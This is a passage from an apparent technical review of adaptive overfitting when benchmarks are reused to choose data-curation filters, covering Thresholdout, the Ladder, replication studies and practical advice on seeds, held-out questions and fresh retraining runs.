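3. Add fresh noise to the tolerance. If the two averages differ by no more than this noisy tolerance, return the training average.
4. Otherwise, return the holdout average plus noise, reduce the budget by one, and draw new noise for T.
5. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

When the averages agree, the analyst gets back the training-set average and learns only that it was about right. The budget therefore limits how often a search may overfit, not how many queries it may make.

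In the no-signal simulation, Dwork and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.04 and used less noise than their proof requires. The classifier no longer overfitted the holdout set, but the accuracy Thresholdout reported could be off by up to 0.04. In a second simulation, they weakly linked 20 attributes to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier.

A curator has no training average in this sense, because the model trains on web text rather than benchmark questions. The proof allows any source for the first estimate, so a score on half of the benchmark can replace the training average. The curator can use this development half freely but queries the other half, the holdout, only through the algorithm. Suppose the tolerance is 4 points, ignoring the noise. If a filter scores 48.0 on the development half and 46.2 on the holdout half, the gap is within the tolerance and the algorithm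 returns 48.0. If a later filter scores 53.0 and 47.0, the gap exceeds the tolerance, so the algorithm returns roughly 47 and uses one unit of budget.

One half of the questions may be harder than the other, in which case every filter would show a gap between its two scores and the budget would soon run out. Submitting each filter's lead over a fixed baseline on each question removes most of this problem. The tolerance is a more serious obstacle, because a search can overfit the development half by almost 4 points before the algorithm detects it, and most winning thresholds lead by less than that. Chance differences would often exceed a much smaller tolerance, since with 500 questions in each half, one model's two scores typically differ by about 3 points.

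### Why noise prevents overfitting

Adaptive overfitting builds up from many small chance gains, and adding noise to the scores can hide these while leaving large differences visible. With 10,000 true-or-false questions, a random answer sheet typically scores within about half a point of 50%. If the organisers add noise with a standard deviation of 2 points to every reported score, the attacker can tell a lucky sheet from an unlucky one only 58% of the time, and the attack gains about a quarter as much. A model that is really 10 points better still stands out. The protection is limited, because the attacker can make up for the noise by submitting about 17 times as many sheets.

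The formal version comes from *differential privacy*, a standard developed to protect individuals in a database. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing any one record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε. In a benchmark, the records are test questions. If ε is 0.01 and an output has a probability of 10%, replacing one question would keep that probability between 9.9% and 10.1%.

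Whatever a curator does with such outputs, including choosing a filter, is equally insensitive to any single question. The resulting model should therefore score about as well on new questions. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the whole interaction is τ-differentially private, the final model's test score exceeds its true score by τ or more with probability at most 3·exp(−τ²n). For a model chosen before anyone saw the test, the corresponding bound is exp(−2τ²n), which is not drastically better.

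Each noisy answer still leaks a little information. Because the noise is independent from one answer to the next, the combined leak from k answers grows roughly like √k rather than k. The number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in the same way:

| What the searcher receives | Growth in the number of questions needed |
|---|---|
| Exact scores, list fixed in advance | ln k |
| Exact scores, adaptive search | k |
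| Scores with noise, adaptive search | √k |
| Thresholdout with budget B | about √B · ln k |
| New questions for each of r rounds | r · ln k |
| Only the best score so far (the Ladder) | ln k |

The row for rounds describes many human searches. A curator might test five widely spaced thresholds, then five more around the best one. Only the second list depends on scores, so there are two rounds, and the simple calculation for a fixed sweep applies to each if each uses a different half of the questions. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) bases the choice of method on the number of rounds, with data splitting or a reusable holdout for a few and noise for many. An agent that revises its filter after every score has as many rounds as candidates, which makes splitting impractical.

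### How much better could a method be?

*Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) reports that efficient methods with noise can answer roughly n² adaptive queries when the searcher may ask about anything. No method can go far beyond that without extra assumptions, such as a limited variety of possible examples. The paper also proves that a method without randomness can fail after only about n queries if the searcher has unlimited computing power. If the searcher has realistic computing power, noise from a pseudorandom generator is enough, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

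For 1,000 questions, n² is a million, far more than any search over filters described so far. Curators are therefore limited by accuracy rather than by the number of queries. *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026) gives the known lower bound on the number of examples needed to answer k queries to within α. When the examples can be varied enough, it is

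n ≥ √k/α + 1/α²

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The second term applies even to a single query. For 200 queries and an accuracy of 2 points, the terms are about 700 and 2,500. At that scale, the known lower bound leaves room for a method under which adaptive choice costs very little. Nobody has found a method that matches the bound in general.

All these results assume that the questions are independent draws. Many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, which makes the answers correlated. In one standard model of correlated data, the known methods support only about n queries instead of n². *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries* (Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer, 2025) shows that this loss is unavoidable under some natural conditions on the method.

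### Revealing less with the Ladder

A leaderboard has to be accurate only about the best model so far, which is easier than answering every query accurately. Blum and Hardt's *Ladder* uses this fact. The organisers fix a margin η and keep a record of the best score. When a new model beats the record by more than η, they publish its score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise, they repeat the old record, so the entrant learns only that the new model did not beat it by more than η.

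Because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the record can rise only about 1/η times. This limits how many different feedback sequences a search could receive. Each sequence determines the next model, so one can list every model that might arise and treat the list as a fixed sweep. With the best choice of margin, the error is at most of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't need one. It accepts a new model if the model's lead exceeds one standard error of the question-by-question difference. They call this test heuristic because it does not correct for repeated use. Even so, a similar rule that requires a lead of one standard deviation would have rejected three of the five changes that Claude Code accepted in the CURATION-BENCH session.

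Bertran and colleagues go further by telling their research agents only whether a model beat the record. If an agent makes at most T submissions, the first always sets a record, so at most C(T − 1, j − 1) sequences of answers can lead to the j-th record, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven records, this gives an error limit of 2.4 points for the first record and 4.7 for the seventh. On all eight data sets, agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well on unseen data as agents that received full scores. Hiding the scores may therefore do little harm to a search's results, although nobody has run the same test on a search over data filters.

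The Ladder's protection depends on having a single score to beat. Curation benchmarks usually report many task scores, and a filter can lead on one weighting of the tasks while trailing on another. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that once the number of separate criteria reaches a constant multiple of ln k, the questions needed can grow like √k again. For k = 200, ln k is about 5.3, while CORE has 22 tasks and DataComp has 38.

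They also attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks with random rules that sent each question to one of two models. One attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. The other saw an entry's score on each task whenever no earlier entry had matched or beaten it on every task. Each then combined the promising rules by majority vote. On average, the first attacker produced a false winner in 49% of trials, meaning an entry that ranked first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones. The second did so in 95%. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, but they are a reason to show an automated search one overall score rather than a full table of task scores.

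### Answering only yes or no

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) reduces the feedback to a yes or no for each hypothesis. A curator would explore freely on development questions, then submit a claim such as "this filter beats the baseline". The curator learns only whether the claim passed a statistical test on the holdout, not its score or p-value, and may keep submitting claims until a set number have passed.

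Hiding the p-values of failed tests matters because a searcher can combine them. Nakkiran and Błasiok give an example in which a scientist tests many variables one at a time, none of which predicts the outcome. Every test fails, but the exact results show whether each variable happened to correlate positively or negatively with the outcome in that data. The scientist can then use those directions to combine the variables into a predictor that passes a test on the same data.

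If the curator tests up to s claims, stops after c successes, and uses a test that passes a false claim with probability at most p, the probability of accepting any false claim is at most s^c · p. When c = 1, this bound is s · p, the same as for a list of s claims fixed in advance, so choosing claims adaptively does not weaken the guarantee. Every result before the first success is a failure, so the curator could have written the same list beforehand by assuming that every test fails.

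A search that keeps improving needs more than one success. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) present REUSE in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* The method is for AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves or other systems. It compares each candidate with the current system in a paired test, and the agent learns only which candidate, if any, replaced the current system. REUSE divides the allowed chance of error, such as 5%, among all possible histories of acceptances, so the standard of proof rises as the search goes on.

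The smallest improvement it can reliably detect is about √(2dL/n), where n is the number of questions, d is the share of questions on which the two systems differ, and L is log(2/δ), with δ the error allowance for that comparison. Suppose d is 20% and there is one candidate per round. With 10,000 questions, the smallest detectable improvement is 1.9 points in round 10 if no candidates have been accepted, and 3.5 points in round 200 if three have been accepted. With 1,000 questions, these rise to 6.0 and 11.2 points.

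Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on an agent that modified a classifier for forest types over 200 rounds, with 2,000 or 10,000 evaluation examples. Under rival rules, up to 20.7% of accepted changes brought no real improvement. REUSE accepted no such changes, and its final classifiers came within 0.04 points of those from the best rival rules. Missing small gains mattered little in that search because larger ones were available, but larger gains may not be available in a search over closely spaced thresholds.

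### The limits for 1,000 and 10,000 questions

The table applies these results to 10 and 200 candidate filters. All figures are in percentage points, and the guarantees hold with 95% probability.

| Questions | Filters | Winner's average luck | Fixed sweep | Two rounds, half the questions each | One-bit Ladder, seventh record | Original Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 29 |
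| 1,000 | 200 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 15 |

The column for average luck uses the earlier formula for equally good candidates that answer the same questions with accuracy near 50%. The values in the other columns are larger because they limit the error in almost every case rather than on average. They also don't account for models' tendency to miss the same questions.

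Thresholdout has the weakest guarantee. With ten queries and a budget of one, the published bound requires about 10,300/τ² holdout questions for an error of at most τ. With 10,000 questions, τ is slightly above 1, so the guarantee allows an error of 100 points, the largest possible. Reducing the error to 2 points would take about 26 million questions. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their simulation worked with far less noise. A curator who copies the simulation's settings is following a sensible procedure, but the proof does not cover it.

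The Generic Holdout is more practical because it can compare two models question by question. Using Wang's rule of thumb for the standard error of such a comparison, a filter must beat the baseline by the following margin to earn the one permitted yes:

| Questions | Up to 10 claims | Up to 200 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

A filter whose true gain equals the margin would pass only about half the time, so a filter needs a larger gain to pass reliably. With 10,000 questions, the method could confirm that a good filter beats no filter, because gains of several points are common in that comparison. It could rarely confirm that keeping 10% of the data beats keeping 15%, because neighbouring thresholds often differ by a point or less. With 1,000 questions, many worthwhile filters would fail.

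A guarantee that is too loose to use is not evidence that a search has overfitted. The guarantee must hold even when the searcher is trying to exploit the test, and results on heavily reused benchmarks have often been much more reliable than in that worst case.

### Noise that more questions cannot remove

These guarantees apply to a submitted model, not to the filter behind it. A model that had a lucky training run would score high even on a perfect holdout set. If all five thresholds in the invented sweep are equally good, unlimited questions would reduce the expected inflation in the winner's score only from 0.70 points to 0.58.

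A curator could apply the same theory to training runs by treating each run as one observation. But n would then be the number of seeds per filter, usually between one and five, which is too small for any limit in the table to be useful.

The guarantees also don't cover whether a gain extends to other tasks, because the holdout questions come from the same tasks as the other questions. Thresholdout, the Ladder and the Generic Holdout could all have correctly certified the gain of Mizrahi and colleagues' filter on its ten target benchmarks, even though that gain did not extend to the 39 others.

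## Have heavily reused benchmarks been overfitted in practice?

Where researchers have been able to check, years of reuse inflated benchmark scores only slightly and hardly changed which models ranked highest. This evidence supports using a reused benchmark to compare a good filter with no filter. It gives much less support for using one to choose between two thresholds whose scores differ by a point, because most of the models in these studies differed by far more than that.

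### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Researchers had tuned models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced a new test set for each. The team repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original and followed the original labeling instructions. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded in about the same years as the originals, and paid online workers to check the labels. They then tested a decade's worth of models on the new images.

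When models were tested on new images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Chance cannot explain such large drops, since a test on 10,000 images has a margin of error of about one point. Either years of tuning had fitted the models to the old images, or the new images were harder.

These explanations predict different changes in the gaps between models. Newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on the old test sets, so overfitting should have inflated their scores the most, and their lead over older models should have shrunk on new images. Recht and colleagues found that the leads grew. The accuracies, in percent, lay close to two straight lines:

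CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

A ten-point lead on the old CIFAR-10 images became a lead of about 17 points on the new ones, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

A single increase in image difficulty could explain both the drop in accuracy and the wider gaps between classifiers. In a simple model from the paper, every classifier has a skill and every image a difficulty, and the chance of a right answer follows a cumulative normal curve in the difference between them. An accuracy of 95% corresponds to 1.64 standard deviations above the middle of the curve, and 85% to 1.04. If harder images lower both values by 0.5, the accuracies become 87% and 70%, close to the 88% and 71% given by the fitted line for CIFAR-10. A shift of 0.35 reproduces the ImageNet line about as well.

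Small differences in how people select images can change accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who agreed that an image showed its category. This share averaged 73% in their main ImageNet test set, where accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original images. It averaged 93% in a version with only the most widely accepted images, where accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the originals.

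However, the original images had an average share of 71%, so by this measure the main new set should not have been harder. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues explained much of the discrepancy in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020). Each measured share was noisy because it came from few workers, so an image that qualified on its measured share tended to have a lower true share. This is another form of selection bias, and correcting for it left about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained.

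Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking evidence can't rule out that reuse inflated every model's score by the same amount, because such inflation would not have shrunk the leads. Detecting it requires fresh questions from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### Fresh questions from the original source

The makers of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, prepared 60,000 test digits in the 1990s but released only 10,000, and the rest were lost. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) worked out the original processing steps and reconstructed the missing 50,000, which provided new test data. By then, hundreds of publications had reported results on the original 10,000.

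| Classifier | Error rate, published digits | Error rate, recovered digits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95% | 3.19% |
| Support vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 1.61% | 2.02% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% |
| Best model from a public challenge | 0.24% | 0.32% |

Error rates rose by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, so any uniform inflation was small in absolute terms. It looks larger in relative terms, since VGG-11 made 43% more errors. Reuse may not explain the whole rise. All the classifiers were tested on the same published digits, which may have been a little easier, and about half of those digits came from only 48 writers.

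The models ranked almost the same on the published digits as on the recovered ones, apart from near-ties such as ResNet-18 and VGG-11, which swapped places. Yadav and Bottou also varied some settings one at a time, much as a curator varies a threshold. The best number of neighbours for the nearest-neighbour classifier was the same on both sets of digits, as were the best settings for the support vector machine. For the network with one hidden layer, 700 units did best on the published digits and 1,100 on the recovered ones, but every size from 300 to 1,100 performed about equally well, so the choice made little difference. Similarly, when a range of filter thresholds all score close to the best, the choice among them should matter little.

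Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, provides similar evidence on a larger scale. It randomly splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Entrants see their public scores throughout the competition, but their private scores decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, some with tens of thousands of entries. In most of the 34 competitions that used accuracy, the average difference was under two points and was about as likely to be negative as positive. The five with larger differences had flawed splits or very little test data. One had a public test set of 90 examples, and another drew all its data from seven people.

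The best entries showed somewhat more sign of overfitting. In one of the four most popular accuracy competitions, the top tenth of entries scored about one point higher on the public part than on the private part, but in another they scored about one point lower. Large gaps were more common than expected by chance, especially among the top entries, although the test for this treats entries as independent when many are near-copies. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that overfitting was at most mild, and suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against it.

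### Tuning on the test set on purpose

These studies could only infer how much the models had been tuned, but Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert controlled the amount of tuning in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They tested eight model designs on each of five benchmarks and repeated every experiment 30 times. Each time, they trained a model at each of 30 random hyperparameter settings, chose one model by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy, and compared their test scores. The table gives the range of differences across the eight designs, in percentage points.

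| Benchmark | Average inflation | Standard deviation between repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08–0.18 | 0.21–0.29 |
| MNIST-1D (artificial signals based on digits) | 0.72–1.56 | 1.76–2.54 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.20–0.85 | 0.76–0.97 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.99–1.58 | 1.21–1.41 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 1.26–2.81 | 1.75–2.73 |

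Tuning on the test set raised the average score in all 40 cases, and in 35 of them by less than one standard deviation. Inflation that small still matters because it always favours the tuned model, so repeated runs don't average it out as they do noise. Inflation of one or two points is also as large as many of the gains that curators report.

When every design was tuned on the test set, the top design stayed the same on all five benchmarks. Only two pairs of designs adjacent in the ranking swapped places, and their scores were 0.30 and 0.14 points apart. When only one design was tuned on the test set, it overtook at least one better rival in 18 of 40 cases. A curator who compares the best of several thresholds with a single unfiltered baseline gives the filtered data the same one-sided advantage.

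The advantage of choosing models by test score rather than validation score also disappeared when Fregonara and colleagues retested their CIFAR-10 choices on the 2,000 new images from Recht and colleagues. Choosing models by their score on those 2,000 images added about 0.4 points, more than twice the largest inflation in the CIFAR-10 row, as expected with a smaller test set.

Even with a separate validation set, a hyperparameter search can finish with a setting that does worse on outside test data than one it had already found. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examines how often this happens. About 60% of searches showed no such loss. In the others, the loss was usually mild, but occasionally the chosen setting was worse than the default.

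### Why reuse did so little harm

In theory, the worst overfitting requires models that are correct by chance on different questions, but real models tend to be correct by chance on the same ones. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. Among models from an automated search over network designs for CIFAR-10, pairs agreed on 97.5% of images, compared with about 94% for independent errors at the models' average accuracy of 96.8%.

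When classifiers make many of the same errors, reusing a test set affects their ranking much less than their scores. Yadav and Bottou give an example with 10,000 test digits, in which one classifier makes 200 errors and another makes 170. Forty of the digits are misclassified only by the first and ten only by the second. The conclusion that the second is better would remain statistically significant after correcting for 4,545 such comparisons. But after only 50 experiments, the margin of error on the first classifier's 2% error rate is already half a percentage point, more than the 0.3-point difference between the two.

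*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that deliberate overfitting becomes harder as the number of classes grows. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but many of the language benchmarks that curators use have two or four possible answers, so they are less protected.

Researchers also rarely exploit a test set as an attacker would. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) proposes a mathematical model of ordinary analysts, such as those whose older results gradually lose influence over what they try next. An AI agent that rereads a complete log of its scores may fit that model less well.

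Another form of restraint is to react only when a score clearly beats the previous best, as in the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi doubt that this protects benchmarks with many task scores. In one version of their attack, on a five-task benchmark, the attacker received feedback only for improvements of more than half a point. False winners still appeared in 67% of trials when the attacker saw individual task scores, compared with 8% when it saw only an overall score. Nobody knows how often this weakness affects ordinary development.

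Successful strategies also tend to be simple. Bertran and colleagues describe an agent that changed about 30 default settings in its recipe for a small language model. Fresh agents matched its performance when given a 16-token description of the recipe, but not an 8-token one. A filter threshold is simpler still, and choosing one of five can carry at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information from the test questions into the training set. This rules out the severe overfitting that builds up over hundreds of adaptive steps, but chance can still inflate the winning threshold's score because it was selected as the highest of five.

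### Leaked questions and selected winners in language models

Language models may also have the test in their training text, a problem called contamination. To check for this, Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new problems that match GSM8K in style and difficulty (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). Accuracy was up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Some model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size, but many of the strongest models showed little or no drop.

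Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions tended to have larger drops on GSM1k, which suggests that contamination was at least partly responsible. The relationship was loose, so other causes may have contributed. A developer who picked training data or checkpoints by their GSM8K score would also see a drop on GSM1k, even if no question had leaked.

*Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025) covers only contamination. It describes versions of GPT-2, a small, old language model, that scored well on leaderboards after training on the benchmark's own material but did not become more capable in general.

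*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mainly examines selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released its Llama 4 models.

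If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had independent noise, the best score would be about two standard deviations too high on average. The real versions surely differed in quality, which would reduce the inflation, and new votes after release would dilute it. The case is still instructive because visitors to the site keep writing new questions, which makes the test hard to memorise but does not stop a company from publishing its luckiest score.

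### How far this applies to threshold sweeps

The models in the image studies were easier to rank than a curator's filter thresholds are. The models that Recht and colleagues tested had accuracies on the original test sets ranging from 83% to 98% for CIFAR-10 and from 21% to 83% for ImageNet. The original ImageNet test set had 50,000 images. If two models disagree on 15% of them, the standard error of the gap in accuracy is 0.17 points, so even a one-point lead is almost six standard errors.

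On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the standard error of a paired comparison is typically about 1.6 points. Run-to-run noise of 0.5 points for each model raises it to about 1.7. A threshold that is truly one point better than its neighbour would therefore score lower 28% of the time. Even on ImageNet, rankings of nearly tied models were unreliable. The first-placed model led the fourth-placed model by 0.4 points on the old images, but on the new images the fourth-placed model came first and the former leader came third.

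Small proxy models may also share fewer errors, which would make comparisons between them noisier. Two models that guess independently on four-option questions are both right or both wrong only 62.5% of the time. On 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 1.9 points, compared with 1.2 for models that agree as often as the ImageNet models did. Weak models can share habits, such as favouring the same answer letter, so the increase in noise may be smaller in practice.

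These studies are least reassuring about luck in training. Kaggle scored the same predictions on both parts of each test set, and Recht and colleagues used models that others had already trained whenever they could. A lucky training run would raise both scores, as in the tests of research agents, so these studies could not detect the luck that a curator loses by retraining.

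## How should a threshold be chosen and its gain reported?

A curator can pick a threshold with an ordinary sweep, but the reported gain should come from new training runs, scored on questions that weren't used to choose the threshold. Choosing a threshold and estimating its gain are separate tasks. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studied how companies pick the best of several options after a randomized experiment. In its simulations, raw scores worked best for picking an option, while correcting the scores helped predict how well that option would do.

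The table lists the steps in order, and its last column shows how many training runs each step adds. The invented sweep took six runs, one for the baseline and one for each of five thresholds.

| Step | What it guards against | Extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the settings, the baseline and the rules | Tries that nobody counts | 0 |
| Divide the tasks and the questions | Luck in the questions, fit to the tasks | 0 |
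| Train a second seed of every setting | A poor choice | 6 |
| Settle ties by a rule | A choice made by noise | 0 |
| Retrain the winner and the baseline, four runs each | Luck in the training runs | 8 |
| Give random data as many tries as the filter | Mistaking many tries for a good filter | 5, or 0 with a calculation |
| Publish the whole sweep | Selection that readers cannot see | 0 |

### Before the first run

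The curator starts by writing down the thresholds, the baseline, the metric, the checkpoint to score and the rule for ties. A list made in advance gives the most reliable count of everything tried, which is needed to estimate how much of the winner's score is luck. The curator should also plan for the strictest or loosest threshold winning, in which case the sweep has to extend further and the added thresholds count as tries. The baseline should be a random sample of the same pool, with the same number of training tokens and as much tuning as the filtered data.

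The learning rate also belongs on the list because it can determine the ranking. Wang and colleagues recommend low rates for proxy models, typically between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶ for language models, which is one or two orders of magnitude below the usual rate. When small models were trained at standard rates, their rankings had a correlation below 0.75 with those from a larger model. At rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation exceeded 0.92. Wang and colleagues also measure how much a data team loses by taking only the best few recipes to full scale, which is a reason to carry two or three thresholds forward if the budget allows.

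Training the baseline more than once before the sweep helps to show how large the noise is. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* calls such a rerun "the control condition rather than an additional experiment", because it shows how far scores move when nothing has changed.

### Dividing the tasks and the questions

The curator needs to hold out some questions from the development tasks, and also whole tasks to show whether a gain is task-specific. The held-out tasks should still test abilities the curator cares about. For example, *Olmo 3* (2025) matches each of its four held-out benchmarks to one broad ability that its developers want.

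Some benchmarks come already divided into validation and test questions. *ALRA* (2026), a study of training small models to imitate larger ones, used ARC-Easy's 570 validation questions for development and its 2,376 test questions for the final comparison. It reserved no separate validation set for several other tasks. A curator without a validation set can split the labeled questions at random, keeping questions about the same passage together.

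The size of each part depends on whether choosing the threshold or reporting its gain needs more precision. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), which tests models that write code for drawings, used 150 examples to choose checkpoints and compare variants, and scored the other 945 only after fixing the checkpoint and procedure. If each example were a right-or-wrong question with accuracy near 50%, the standard error would be 4.1 points on the 150 examples and 1.6 points on the 945. Such a small development part suits choices between options that score very differently. Scores at neighbouring thresholds often differ by a point or less, so an even split is a better default for a threshold sweep.

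Splitting the questions evenly makes the choice of threshold slightly worse. In the invented sweep, with run-to-run noise of 0.5, halving the development questions raises the question-sampling noise from 0.33 to 0.47 and the total noise from 0.6 to 0.68. This also inflates the winning threshold's development score slightly more, but that no longer matters because the curator won't report that score as the gain.

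### Seeds, pairs and ties

Few pretraining studies repeat their runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) says that replication with independent seeds is uncommon at its scale, although it used three seeds for most of its own main comparisons. *SPICE* (2026), a study of distributed pretraining, trained every configuration once and used the compute for tuning instead. It cites a related study in which the standard deviation of the loss across seeds was at most 0.011, and it rounds its own losses to two decimals. Training each configuration once is a sensible way to save compute, but with that much seed variation, the difference between two single runs could have a standard deviation of 0.016, so the second decimal may still be noise.

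Each repeat should change everything that would change in a real rerun. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the standard deviation in loss across three sets of five models. It was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the data order changed, 0.0076 when only the weights changed, and 0.0072 when only the order changed. Changing either one alone produced nearly as much variation as changing both, so holding one fixed does little to reduce the noise in a comparison.

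Pairing can help more when the two recipes share most of their training. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a warm-up on artificial strings before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the average score without the warm-up was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and the gain within each seed was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7. The standard error of the average gain is about 0.07 if the runs are paired by seed and 0.18 if they are not. Two filter thresholds select different documents, so sharing a seed probably cancels less of the noise. Pairing requires no extra runs, but the curator should calculate the error from the observed differences rather than assume that pairing reduced it. On a grammar test in the same study, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have shown a loss or a gain.

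A curator can save compute by running second seeds only for thresholds that could still turn out to be the best. In *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) dropped settings once a statistical test showed them to be worse than the current best. This typically made their searches two to five times faster.

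Suppose the curator treats a threshold as tied with the best if their scores differ by at most one standard deviation of the difference between two scores, here 0.6 × √2 = 0.85 points, and then picks the loosest of the tied thresholds. In the invented sweep, thresholds 2, 3 and 4 tie, so the curator picks 2. If the curator allows two standard deviations, all five tie and the curator picks 1. The curator therefore has to fix this margin beforehand, or it becomes another setting to tune. Picking the loosest filter makes sense because it leaves more text, and because looser filters often work better for larger models and longer training.

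### How many fresh runs?

The curator trains new models on data filtered at the chosen threshold and on the baseline data, using seeds not used in the sweep, and scores them once on the held-out questions and tasks. The winner's original model can't be reused, even with new questions, because a lucky training run may do well on those too. The baseline's original model can be included if the curator would have retested the baseline whatever its score, since it wasn't picked for scoring high.

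With *r* fresh runs of each recipe, the standard error of the difference is *s*√(2/*r*). The best estimate from the sweep was that all five thresholds were equally good, so the expected gain is 1.1 for any of them. The table assumes *s* = 0.6, and its last column gives the chance of detecting a true gain of 1.1 at the 5% significance level.

| Fresh runs of each | Standard error | 95% interval if the measured gain is 1.1 | Chance of detecting a true gain of 1.1 |
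|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | −0.6 to 2.8 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.1 to 2.1 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.3 to 1.9 | 74% |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.5 to 1.7 | 96% |

These intervals treat *s* as known. A curator who estimates *s* from the fresh runs alone needs wider intervals. The interval would then include zero with three runs of each recipe, start at 0.06 with four, and start at 0.46 with eight.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of *g*, the number of runs of each recipe is roughly

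r = 16s²/g²

Detecting a gain of 1.1 therefore takes five runs. A curator who trusted the sweep's inflated gain of 1.8 would plan only two, and would have a 45% chance of detecting the real gain. Detecting a difference of 0.5 points between neighbouring thresholds takes 23 runs of each, which is seldom worth the compute. It's usually better to test the filter against the baseline and leave the exact threshold unsettled.

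More runs reduce only run-to-run noise. If the question-sampling noise is again 0.33, four runs give a standard error of 0.59, eight give 0.53, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.47. At that point, adding held-out questions is a better use of effort than adding runs.

The eight fresh runs would take about 30,000 H100 hours at the scale of Li and colleagues' threshold sweep. At Li and colleagues' smallest scale, they would take about 200 hours, and a retest could still show whether the small-scale gain was real.

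Retests like this are feasible. *ReScraper* (2026) compares two ways of cleaning web text. With one run of each on a 400-million-parameter model, its own method led by 0.0140 on CORE. With five seeds of each, the lead was 0.0123 (standard error 0.0024), and its worst run beat the other method's best. Seed luck can't explain that lead, but the repeated runs were scored on the same questions, and the researchers repeated runs only at their smallest scale.

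A small held-out check can give a more accurate estimate of the gain than a larger selection set. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines searches in which a model repeatedly revises an instruction. The searches' own scores overstated the gain by 1.8 to 10.8 points on average, depending on the size of the selection set. After a search with 16 selection items, scoring only the first and last instructions on 64 unused items estimated the gain with less error than the search's own score did when it used 64 selection items.

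When a retest finds no clear gain, reporting the interval is much more informative than reporting "no significant difference", because the interval shows how large a gain the data can rule out. For example, *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* reports that its paired runs rule out an improvement in loss larger than 0.0049 at one training budget and 0.0003 at another.

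### The random baseline and the published record

If a filter's threshold was chosen as the best of five tries, the filter should be compared with the best of five random selections. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) makes this argument about prompts, where researchers often try many wordings and report the best. It compares the best prompt with the expected best of the same number of random guessers, and advises against using the test set until the prompt beats that baseline. In a sample of 20 papers, three stated that they reported the maximum over several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of tries.

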